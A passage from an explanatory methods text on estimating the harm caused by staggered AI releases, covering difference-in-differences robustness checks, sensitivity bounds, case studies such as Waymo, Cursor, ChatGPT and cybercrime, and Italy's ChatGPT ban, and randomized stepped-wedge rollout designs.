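When a model launches worldwide on one day, or its weights are public, there may be no group without access and no stable record from which to forecast harm without the release. The analyst should then report the amount of harm and the number of users, investigate individual cases, and give no estimate of the release's effect. An estimate of zero from comparing two groups with similar tools would be worse than no estimate, because readers could take it as evidence of safety.

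## Testing the assumptions and stating how wrong the estimate could be

If enough regions remain without the product to allow an estimate, the analyst can check it most simply by repeating the calculation in cases where the true effect is zero.

### False adoption dates

For this check, the analyst pretends the release happened earlier than it did and uses only data from before the real release. In the invented country, the July cohort might get a false release date at the start of April. If trends were parallel, fraud in that cohort should change from March to June by about as much as fraud in the waiting regions.

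Egami and Yamauchi (2022), in *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs*, illustrate this with Vietnam, which abolished elected councils in about 12 percent of its communes in 2009. Researchers had data on public services for 2006, 2008 and 2010, so they could treat 2008 as if it came after the abolition. An estimate far from zero would cast doubt on the design, but one near zero would show only that trends were parallel up to 2008, and the study's estimate depends on parallel trends from 2008 to 2010. Roth and colleagues give the example of estimating the effect of bar mitzvahs on boys' height by using girls as the comparison group. Boys and girls grow at about the same pace until around 13 and then diverge, so every false date before that age would pass the test, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the later difference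 in height to bar mitzvahs.

False dates are most informative when the analyst chooses them the way the developer chose the real ones. If the developer opened regions after a calm month, the analyst should find earlier calm months and place the false dates just after them. Any regression to the mean will then show up as a false effect. The artificial dates in the New York policing study were not matched to the real ones in this way.

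### Outcomes the product should not affect

A test with a false release date can't detect something that changed at the same time as the real release. To check for that, the analyst needs a second outcome, measured over the same months, that the product shouldn't affect. Theft of bank cards from letterboxes might work. If it rises by 1 case more in the July cohort than in the waiting regions, local crime or people's willingness to report it has probably changed too.

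Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro (2019), in *Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design*, use such a variable to correct the estimate. In a simple version, suppose a crime wave that adds 1 card theft normally adds 2 frauds. The 1 extra theft then implies that the crime wave caused 2 of the 5 extra frauds, which leaves 3 to attribute to the release.

The correction fails if the release affects card theft. If thieves give up stealing cards to run AI scams, thefts fall by 1 and the correction wrongly raises the estimate from 5 to 7. The second outcome must also respond to the suspected confounder. Road accidents would probably pass this check whatever happened to crime, so passing would not be evidence against confounding.

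### Leaving out one cohort at a time

Suppose a release has five cohorts of equal size, with estimated effects of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 16. The average is 5, but without the last cohort it is 2.25. That cohort may have the wrong adoption date, or a local gang may have become active there. Its banks may also be unusually weak, in which case the 16 is real and matters more than the average. The analyst should find out which explanation is right before dropping the cohort. Leaving out one comparison region at a time shows whether the estimate depends on any one of them. These checks can't detect an error that affects every cohort alike.

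### When agreement between estimators means little

Agreement between estimators, which analysts often find reassuring, doesn't show that their shared assumptions hold. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and imputation both assume parallel trends, and they gave the same wrong answers when fraud surged in region C.

Comparing estimators that make different assumptions can add less evidence than it seems to. Egami and Yamauchi combine ordinary difference-in-differences with a version that allows the gap between the groups to grow at a constant rate. When periods are of equal length, the second version subtracts the false-date estimate from the ordinary one. The two therefore agree if and only if the false-date estimate is zero, so comparing them repeats the false-date test.

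*Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (Liu and Xu, 2026) simulates an adopter that is much more exposed to a drifting hidden influence than any of the 38 comparison units. Intervals meant to contain the true effect at least 90 percent of the time contained it 30 percent of the time with difference-in-differences and 21 percent with synthetic control. An analyst who ran both methods might well have seen them agree, even though both were unreliable. With a model that allowed for the hidden influence, the intervals contained the true effect 88 percent of the time.

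Agreement between two methods is useful when the suspected flaw would make their estimates differ. For example, a national wave of scams or a steady difference in growth between regions would make a forecast and a regional comparison give different estimates. If the two agree, neither problem is likely to be large, unless other errors happen to offset it. A safeguard that starts on the release date would still bias both estimates.

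### Why passing a test of earlier trends proves little

Suppose the release has no effect, but fraud in the July cohort was already gaining 2 cases a quarter on the waiting regions. Suppose also that each quarterly estimate has a standard error of 1. The false-date test detects a trend when the estimate is more than 1.96 from zero, which happens about half the time. The estimate for July to September has the same average and standard error, so it too is significant about half the time. The test therefore misses this trend about half the time, even though the trend raises the rate of false findings of harm from the nominal 5 percent to about 50 percent.

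In published studies, the usual test for an earlier trend can miss one large enough to distort the estimate. In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted estimates for the periods before and after a policy, and could analyse 12 of them. None of the 12 discussed how large an earlier trend its data could rule out. Roth calculated how steep a straight-line trend would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80 percent of the time. The bias from such a trend was often as large as the paper's reported effect. In the worst case, with a trend that the test would detect half the time, the 95 percent confidence interval had only a 24 percent chance of containing the true effect.

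Using an estimate only when it passes the test can also make the bias worse. In the invented example, the test uses the change from March to June, and the effect estimate uses the change from June to September. If June's fraud in the July cohort is low by chance, the first rise looks small and the test passes, but the second rise looks large. If the noise is independent from month to month, the average bias is 2 cases across all possible datasets and 2.4 cases across those that pass. In the 12 papers Roth examined, this selection increased the bias in the first period after adoption by as much as 103 percent.

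Reporting only the studies that pass therefore removes some biased studies, but the biased ones that remain are more biased on average than before. Suppose that some studies have the trend of 2 cases and the others have none.

| Share of studies with the trend | Average bias if all are reported | Average bias if only those that pass are reported |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 |

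Screening studies helps if most of them are sound, but otherwise it does harm. Most studies of AI releases may well be unsound, because developers often choose release dates with future harm in mind, so screening them could make the estimate worse.

A better test requires the analyst to show that any earlier trend was small. Suppose the false-date estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 1. It passes the usual test easily, but the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the trend is 2.1. An analyst who had promised to rule out a trend of 2 would have to report failure.

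A longer record also helps because it gives differences between the groups more time to emerge, as the World Bank blog Development Impact points out. But Roth notes that old data add little when adoption depends on recent events. For example, trends from before 2019 are almost no help in studying COVID-19 cases, and fraud records from before chatbots existed are little better for studying AI scams.

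### Bounds on the error

The analyst can instead ask how far trends would have to depart from parallel to change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, use the departures before adoption as the yardstick. Let δ_t be the gap between adopters and the comparison group in month t that would have existed without the release, measured relative to the gap in the last month before it. Their main assumption is

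|δ_t − δ_{t−1}| ≤ M × (largest month-to-month departure before the release)

for every month after the release. M = 0 means parallel trends, and M = 1 means that later departures are no larger than the largest earlier one. Rambachan and Roth suggest 1 as a natural benchmark when the data cover about as many periods before adoption as after it.

Suppose the analyst counts only impersonation fraud and estimates that the release added 3 cases per 100,000 residents in September, the release's third month. The largest earlier month-to-month departure was 0.5. The limit applies to each month's departure, and these departures can add up, so the possible error by September is three times as large as in July.

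| M | Largest possible error by September | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 2.25 to 3.75 |
| 1 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 to 6 |

The conclusion that the release added fraud holds until later departures reach twice the size of the largest earlier one, so its *breakdown value* is 2. If the estimate were still 3 in December, the sixth month, the breakdown value would be only 1.

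These ranges leave out sampling error. If the estimate of 3 has a standard error of 0.6, adding 1.96 standard errors at each end widens the range for M = 1 to between 0.3 and 5.7, and the breakdown value falls to about 1.2. This calculation still treats the 0.5 as exact, whereas Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals also allow for noise in the earlier departures, so the analyst no longer gains from having a short or noisy record.

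Knowing why the July regions went first can narrow the range. If the developer chose them because their fraud was growing fast, the estimate is too high, if anything, and the range for M = 1 becomes 1.5 to 3. If the gap had been widening by a steady 0.5 a month, the analyst can extend that line and assume a limit on how much its slope changes. By September, the line accounts for 1.5 of the 3 cases, leaving an estimated effect of 1.5. If the slope can change by up to 0.1 each month, the error around the line is at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the effect lies between 0.9 and 2.1.

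*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets the analyst give some earlier periods more weight than others. If the 0.5 came from an unusual month two years ago and recent departures were at most 0.2, using only the recent months gives a range of 2.4 to 3.6. The analyst should choose the weights before seeing the estimate, so that they aren't chosen to make the range narrow. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) applies similar bounds to synthetic control, where the adopter may grow at a different rate from the regions in its mixture.

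How reassuring a breakdown value is depends on what else was changing during the period. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and the discussion site Reddit, reports values of 0.30 for daily comments and 0.50 for the number of people commenting each day. Departures about a third as large as the largest earlier one would make the result for daily comments compatible with no effect. That result is fragile, given how quickly internet use is changing. Even a value of 2, which would be strong in a quiet year, would be weak if a rival AI product launched in the same month.

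The bounds also fail if a developer correctly foresees a surge that the earlier data give no sign of. When fraud surged in region C, the largest earlier departure was zero, so for any M the method would have given region B an effect of exactly −4 instead of 2.

### When people prepare for an announced launch

Rambachan and Roth assume that nobody responds before the release. But once a developer announces a launch date, scammers may postpone a campaign until they have the better tool, which would lower fraud in the last month before release, or sell fake early access, which would raise it. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues note in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (2025) that a difference before adoption can reflect either anticipation or trends that were not parallel.

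Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, allows for both at once. For the effect h months after release,

effect = estimate + anticipation effect in the last month before release − sum of the h monthly departures from parallel trends

For the banks that tightened their checks in May, this gives 5 − 2 − 0 = 3.

An announcement date helps separate the two problems, because people can't respond to a launch they haven't heard of. Suppose the developer announced the July release at the end of May. Until then, monthly departures in impersonation fraud were at most 0.2. In June, fraud in the July cohort fell by 0.5 relative to the waiting regions. If ordinary departures stayed within 0.2, preparation for the launch lowered June's fraud by between 0.3 and 0.7. With M = 1, later departures can total up to 0.6 in either direction by September,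 so the effect is between 3 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 1.7 and 3 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

This range is narrower than the earlier 1.5 to 4.5 because most of June's fall no longer counts as evidence of unstable trends. But a monthly departure of only 0.77, rather than 1, would now bring the effect down to zero. Fenaroli found a similar pattern for Medicare Part D, a prescription-drug benefit that became law in December 2003 and began in January 2006. Older people had two years to put off buying medicines. After Fenaroli allowed for that delay, smaller departures could overturn the finding that the benefit raised drug spending, though the finding still held at M = 1.

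AI launches rarely have such a long window, and monthly data would be useless for one as short as GPT-5.6's preview. Fenaroli's version for staggered adoption also uses only never-treated units for comparison. If the developer publishes its whole schedule, scammers in the October regions may be holding back too.

### Intervals for a single region

When only one region gets a product first, there is no group of adopters to average over. With Liu and Xu's *conformal inference*, the analyst compares that region's forecast error with the errors for regions without access. To get those errors, the analyst hides each of the other regions' outcomes in turn and predicts them by the same rule.

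Suppose one region adopts, 19 others have no access, and the analyst forecasts fraud in each region from that region's own past. Fraud in the adopting region is 5 cases above its forecast. The two largest forecast errors among the other 19 are 6 and 4 in absolute size. If the true effect is c, the adopter's forecast error is |5 − c|. A 90 percent interval excludes any c that would make this error one of the two largest of the 20. That happens when the error exceeds 4, so the interval runs from 1 to 9.

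The method requires *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the regions' labels must leave the joint distribution of their forecast errors unchanged. In practice, the adopting region's outcomes without the release must be no harder to predict than those of the other regions. The method does not require random adoption or stationarity.

Selection into timing can easily break this requirement. In the earlier example of access after a calm month, a forecast from each region's latest figure is 4 cases too low for the adopter, even though the release has no effect. If errors elsewhere are around 1 case, we would conclude with great confidence that the release caused harm. Using the same rule for every region doesn't help, because the developer picked the one region for which the rule works badly. Liu and Xu suggest also predicting the last few periods before adoption. Repeated misses there are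 a warning, but accurate predictions don't rule out the problem, because the errors can be exchangeable before adoption and not after it.

The method also needs many comparison regions. With one adopter and only the invented country's eight waiting regions for comparison, a 90 percent interval would include every possible effect. To estimate the average effect on several adopters, Liu and Xu compare them with equally large groups of units without access. This requires at least nine such units per adopter, so the July cohort would need at least 36.

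### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. Who chose the release dates, and what did they know about future harm? Without an answer, good results on the other checks count for much less.
2. Did the same people record the harm in the same way everywhere, before and after the release?
3. Could people in the comparison group use the product or a close rival, or suffer harm from those who had it?
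4. Do the false dates imitate the way the developer chose the real ones, and how large a trend could the test have missed?
5. Did an outcome that the product can't affect, but the suspected confounder can, stay level after the release?
6. Does the result depend on a single cohort or comparison region?
7. Would the flaw that worries you most push the reported estimators in different directions?
8. What is the breakdown value for each month, and did anything happen after the release that was bigger than anything before it?
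9. When did users, attackers and defenders first hear of the release?
10. Did the analyst choose the checks before seeing the results, and report the ones that failed?

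## What studies of staggered AI adoption have found

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI products, but mostly to outcomes other than harm. The reliability of their estimates depends largely on who chose the timing. Software teams decided when to adopt the coding tool Cursor, while Facebook and the driverless-taxi company Waymo chose where to launch next. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to almost everyone at once, and the Italian government later blocked it for about four weeks.

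### Software projects that chose their own dates

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* follows projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, month by month from January 2024 to August 2025. It compares 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that never added a Cursor settings file. The study dates adoption from the first such file in a project's public history, and most of these files appeared between August 2024 and March 2025.

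The outcomes come from SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. SonarQube counts warnings about possible bugs, security flaws and code that is hard to maintain, and scores complexity, meaning how hard the code is for a person to follow. In the study's main estimates, which use imputation, adopting Cursor raised warnings by 30 percent and complexity by 42 percent. But neither rose significantly when the analysis was repeated in an appendix with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. The table gives 95 percent intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

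| | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | +30% (18 to 44) | −10% (−30 to +14) |
| Complexity | +42% (27 to 57) | −4% (−23 to +20) |

The study attributes the disagreement partly to noise, since many cohorts have fewer than 100 projects. Noise probably doesn't explain all of it, because the second method's intervals exclude the first method's estimates. The study also notes that only imputation adjusted for changes in the projects after adoption, such as code growth.

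Alternatively, adopters' code may already have been growing faster than their matches' code. If so, imputation would attribute more of that growth to Cursor, because the method's baseline includes all the earlier months. Adopters were 496 days old on average, compared with 681 for their matches, and young projects often grow quickly. The study's test found no significant divergence in trends, but such tests often miss divergences large enough to matter.

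To find the matches, the researchers estimated each project's chance of adopting Cursor from its age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its longer history. For each adopter, they picked three projects in the same programming language with a similar chance. This accounts for teams that adopted because their project had been growing, but not for teams that adopted because they were about to start a large piece of work.

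Suppose two projects have each added 2,000 lines of code a month since February. In August, one team starts building a mobile app that will take 10,000 lines that month with or without Cursor, and installs Cursor to help. The other team adds its usual 2,000. The projects' histories match perfectly, but comparing them in August would wrongly attribute the extra 8,000 lines to Cursor, along with the warnings and complexity those lines bring.

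The results look much as they would if many projects had adopted Cursor at the start of a burst of work. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, and the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high, but both are totals for the whole body of code, so they would stay high after any burst of work. The study suggests instead that developers were excited by Cursor, then became frustrated and partly gave it up, which would produce the same pattern.

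Some evidence suggests that Cursor itself made code more complex. In a second model that adjusts for the amount of code, complexity was still about 9 percent higher with Cursor (95 percent interval 3 to 16), while warnings were no higher. The main effects were also larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings wrote most of the code. But teams with the most work planned may also use Cursor most.

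Warnings and code complexity are not harms in themselves, since a warning can be a false alarm and convoluted code can run for years without failing. Measuring harm would require records of outages, security breaches or losses. The study also doesn't compare programming with AI to programming without it, because 382 of the 806 adopters may have used other AI coding tools as well, and some of the matched projects probably used such tools too.

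### Facebook's launch, college by college

A study of Facebook's staggered rollout offers a better model for measuring harm. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other American colleges in stages, and admitted the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students' answers to a national health survey at colleges that had Facebook with answers at colleges that did not yet have it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect.

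Facebook generally reached selective colleges first, which would bias the estimate if life at those colleges was becoming more stressful for other reasons. The study found no sign of diverging trends before Facebook arrived. That makes this bias less likely, although a new source of stress could have arrived at the same time as Facebook.

Several features of Facebook's college launch are hard to find in AI releases. The survey asked about depression and anxiety without mentioning Facebook, so publicity about the site was unlikely to change who reported a problem. Early users needed an email address from a participating college, which kept out most students at other colleges. Students waiting for Facebook also had no close substitute, whereas people waiting for a new AI assistant can usually use a competing one.

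### Waymo's cities and roads

Driverless taxis are the AI product with the best injury data. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
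|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

There were about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the expected 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty due to chance puts the reduction between roughly 85 and 99 percent, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

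The benchmark combines police crash records with estimates of how far people drive in each area, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70 percent of its driving downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet with 2.8 injury crashes per million miles would match the unadjusted human average but be 42 percent below the adjusted benchmark.

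The last step adjusts for unreported crashes. The regulator NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the human crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without this step, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

These adjustments matter a great deal because the benchmark varies much more across the five areas (from 1.95 to 6.71) than Waymo's own injury rate does (from 0.52 to 0.86). The differences between cities in Waymo's apparent advantage therefore come mostly from the benchmark.

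*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison from the road-safety institute IIHS, used data up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the companies' description of each driverless-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than scaling up the human figures. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that might have qualified, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval 60 to 75 percent), and its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81 percent lower.

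The results varied more by city. Waymo's rate for crashes of all kinds was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Scaling up for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to busy districts, while Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area. Waymo's injury-crash rate in the city was still about 76 percent below their lower human rate. The two comparisons handle unreported crashes quite differently, so an error in that step is unlikely to explain such a large advantage.

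Some of the advantage has nothing to do with driving, because almost half of the Waymos that crashed in the IIHS study had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to measure how much this matters across several companies. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless-car crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. When only driverless cars with passengers were counted, the 28 percent rose to 44 percent, closing about 42 percent of the gap. Having fewer people in cars reduces injuries, but that reduction isn't evidence that the software avoids violent crashes.

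Jang also shows how a company's routines can distort a measure of severity. In the federal reports, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. The automated car was usually hit while standing still, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Counting every towed car as a serious crash would therefore make automated cars look more dangerous than they are.

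The main selection threat is that Waymo decides which cities, roads and conditions its cars are ready for. Adjusting for location makes the comparison fairer in the places Waymo chose but provides little evidence about other places. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, notes that over 90 percent of 116 million Waymo miles came from three metropolitan areas. Each software release can also change the risk, so an average over several years may not reflect the risk of the cars now arriving in a new city.

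Injuries may not have fallen in the cities where Waymo launched, even though its cars crash less per mile, because some taxi trips replace a walk or a bus ride instead of a drive, and empty cars add traffic. A difference-in-differences study of each city's total injuries would account for these changes, but the effect would be far too small to detect. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, people drove 222 billion miles. If each of Waymo's 50 million miles had replaced a human-driven mile, total injury crashes would have fallen by about 0.02 percent.

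### ChatGPT and cybercrime

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, with no region or group of customers held back to serve as a comparison. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, therefore used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend in a single series and looks for a break at the release date:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁ × (weeks since the start) + β₂ × (1 after the release, 0 before) + β₃ × (weeks since the release) + ε_t

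Here β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend. Luu and Samuel applied the model to data from two websites that collect reports of abuse. AbuseIPDB lists internet addresses that people or security software have reported for attacks or spam, and its series runs from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, and its series runs from January 2021 to October 2023. The first column below is calculated from the published coefficients.

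| Reports per week | Expected at the release date | Jump (95% interval) | Change in weekly trend (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious addresses | 4.6 million | +1.12 million (0.63 to 1.61 million) | −16,670 (−35,300 to +1,961) |
| Cryptocurrency scams | 950 | +722 (416 to 1,028) | +10 (0.3 to 20) |

After ChatGPT's release, reports of malicious addresses rose by about a quarter and reports of cryptocurrency scams by about three-quarters. Both increases are unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimates include the effects of anything else that changed at around the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks before the release, which may have created openings for scammers and made victims readier to report them. Reports also rise when more people or more security programs use the reporting websites. Luu and Samuel found that scam reports still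 rose after adjusting for the price of Bitcoin. They note that a control series would help to rule out other explanations, but they didn't use one.

The immediate jump is also suspicious. Criminals had to try the new tool, find a use for it and build it into their work, which would fit a gradual rise better.

Studies of what criminals write to each other suggest a slower and more uneven uptake. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a large archive of cybercrime forums, found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that matched their list of AI terms, and analysed about 3,200 of them in detail. They found little disruption. Most adoption was in activities that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running social-media bots and some romance scams. People with few skills mostly preferred ready-made attack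 scripts to code from a chatbot.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. AI terms appeared in only 0.30 percent of roughly 373,000 posts and comments, and 62 percent of those mentions were in a single community about hacking. Mentions became about 20 times as frequent after ChatGPT's release, but the community on bank fraud didn't mention AI until 18 months later, in May 2024, and the one on money laundering didn't until February 2025.

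Forum posts are an imperfect measure of AI use, and a worse one of harm. A scammer who writes better emails with ChatGPT has no reason to post about it, and Hughes and colleagues did not aim to cover organised crime groups or governments. Still, if AI had caused a quarter of a normal week's malicious traffic almost overnight, the forums would probably show much faster adoption, so most of the jump seems more likely to have had other causes.

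The forum evidence is much less informative about newer models. Sundriyal and colleagues' data end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 2026 and found that threads mentioning Claude increased rapidly in early 2026. Low uptake of 2023 chatbots is a poor guide to what criminals could do with a model that finds and exploits software flaws.

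### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban late that month. The authority wasn't responding to anything programmers were doing. Everyone in the country lost access on the same day, so eager and reluctant users couldn't choose different dates. Selection into timing is therefore much less of a worry than in the Cursor study.

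*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) both use the ban to study software work, comparing GitHub users in Italy with those in nearby countries. They reach opposite conclusions about less experienced programmers.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
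| Compared with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | About a week either side of the start of the ban | Eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it |
| Less experienced users without ChatGPT | About 10 percent more likely to produce something on a given day | Lost more productivity than experienced users |
| All users without ChatGPT | About 5 percent more likely to produce something | Productivity fell by 6.4 percent |

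The studies cover different time spans, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Kreitmeir and Raschky base their figures on the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, and the effect shrank over the following days. Beginners may have stopped debugging faulty code from ChatGPT and finished what they could do alone, then struggled with harder tasks later in the month. The measures also differed, since one study recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day, while the other combined new projects, code changes and requests to merge code.

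The Easter holiday is another possible cause. Those first two days were the Monday and Tuesday before Easter, when many Spaniards are on holiday, which could have lowered activity in the comparison group and made Italians look busy by comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran a placebo test on activities that don't involve ChatGPT, such as creating a wiki page, and concluded that seasonal factors were unlikely to explain their results. But people rarely do those things, so the test may not be very sensitive.

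Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians got around the ChatGPT ban by using VPNs, which hide a user's location. Such workarounds would shrink any measured effect of the ban. Bonabi and colleagues argue that workarounds and switching to other AI models had little influence on their results. Both studies also measure the effect of losing a familiar tool, which may differ from the effect of getting it for the first time.

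Neither study measured harm. A researcher could use the same dates to compare reported fraud in Italy and France in April 2023, but the result would be hard to interpret because the ban would have affected ordinary Italians' access to ChatGPT far more than swindlers' access. Swindlers outside Italy could still use it against Italian victims, and those in Italy could use it through a VPN.

### Staged releases of frontier models

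None of these studies estimates the harm from a staged release of a frontier model, and such an estimate may not exist yet. In their review of research on AI and cybercrime, Hughes and colleagues cited one comparison of data from before and after a release, by Luu and Samuel, but everyone got that product at once. The Waymo comparisons and a trial that counted medical errors in Kenyan clinics do address harm to people, but neither involved giving a frontier model to some of the public before the rest.

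The effect of releasing Mythos Preview in stages would be hard to estimate even with good records. About 50 organisations got access in April 2026, and about 150 more were due to join from June. Suppose each organisation has a 20 percent chance of a serious security incident in any month, and that someone has recorded every incident since February. If access had no effect, the first group would have about 20 incidents in its two months of exclusive access. If access doubled that number, a difference-in-differences analysis using the other 150 as the comparison would have only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the increase. That figure also assumes parallel trends, which is doubtful given how Anthropic chose its partners.

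## Arranging a release so that its effect can be estimated

If a developer sets its release dates by lottery, the dates can't depend on what anyone expects about future harm, which removes the main weakness of the estimates described so far. The developer has to decide on the lottery before launch, but it can still be cautious.

### Random order within risk groups

Suppose the developer in the invented country ranks the twelve regions by last year's fraud and divides them into four risk groups of three. In each group it draws lots to decide which region gets the assistant in July, which in October and which in January. Every cohort then has one region from each risk group, so the high-fraud regions can't all end up in the same cohort by chance.

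Medical researchers call this kind of schedule a *stepped-wedge trial*. Every unit starts without the product and eventually gets it on a randomly chosen date. In *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, ten hospitals spent 24 weeks without a new prescribing programme, then started it one at a time, two weeks apart, in random order.

If the assistant in the regional example adds 5 fraud cases per 100,000 residents in a region's first three months of access and 8 in each later quarter, average monthly fraud might look like this.

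| | April–June | July–September | October–December | January–March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July cohort | 39 | 50 | 55 | 56 |
| October cohort | 40 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| January cohort | 41 | 47 | 49 | 55 |

A different comparison is informative in each quarter.

| Quarter | Comparison | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September | July cohort with the other two | (50 − 39) − (46.5 − 40.5) = 5 | Effect of the first three months of access |
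| October–December | July cohort with January cohort | (55 − 39) − (49 − 41) = 8 | Effect of months four to six |
| October–December | October cohort with January cohort | (53 − 40) − (49 − 41) = 5 | Effect of the first three months, at a later date |
| January–March | July cohort with January cohort | (56 − 39) − (55 − 41) = 3 | How much more harm longer access does |

The last comparison can't show the effect of access, because nobody is still waiting. A difference of 3 could come from effects of 8 and 5 or from effects of 3 and 0. To keep measuring the effect, the developer needs a *holdout group*, such as one region per risk group that waits until the following July.

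Even with random dates, the analyst has to subtract the national trend. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* reviewed ten trials and found that one did not adjust for trends over time.

Random dates also let the analyst use earlier data more efficiently. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, consider estimates of the form

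estimate = gap after release − β × gap before release

For July to September, the gap after release is 50 − 46.5 = 3.5 and the gap before release is 39 − 40.5 = −1.5. Difference-in-differences sets β to 1, which gives 5, while ignoring the earlier gap (β = 0) gives 3.5. Any fixed β gives the right answer on average over all the ways the lottery could have turned out. The most precise β depends on how well earlier outcomes predict later ones, and the analyst can estimate it from the data.

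Because the cohort was drawn by lottery, the analyst can also calculate how often chance alone would produce such a result. Picking one region from each of four groups of three gives 3⁴ = 81 possible July cohorts. If the assistant had no effect anywhere, fraud would have been the same whichever cohort the developer drew, so the analyst can repeat the July to September calculation for all 81. If the real cohort gives the largest estimate, the one-sided p-value is 1/81, or about 1 percent.

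### Protecting the lottery

Even when dates are assigned at random, people who dislike theirs may change them. Chicago's police department randomly assigned officers' dates for a course on treating the public fairly, but some officers may have volunteered to go early. The data recorded only when each officer trained, so Roth and Sant'Anna couldn't compare officers by assigned date. They left out pilot and special units, which hadn't followed the lottery. When they included those officers, use of force before training differed between cohorts more than chance would explain.

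Among the remaining 5,537 officers, they found no significant effect on complaints and could rule out a fall of more than 13 percent. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which doesn't rely on random dates, could rule out only falls of more than 33 percent. A developer should therefore record both the assigned date and the actual date for every unit, and use the assigned date in the main analysis.

Keeping release dates secret can limit anticipation. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes a trial of sepsis alerts on 45 hospital wards in which a coordinator outside the trial kept the random order secret and revealed each group's date one month ahead. A month's notice of an AI release would give banks some time to prepare, but it would give scammers the same warning if the date leaked.

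Outsiders also need a way to check that the dates were random. Athey and Imbens prove that outcome data can't show this without further information or assumptions. The developer should therefore publish the risk groups and the method of drawing lots before the draw.

### From access to use

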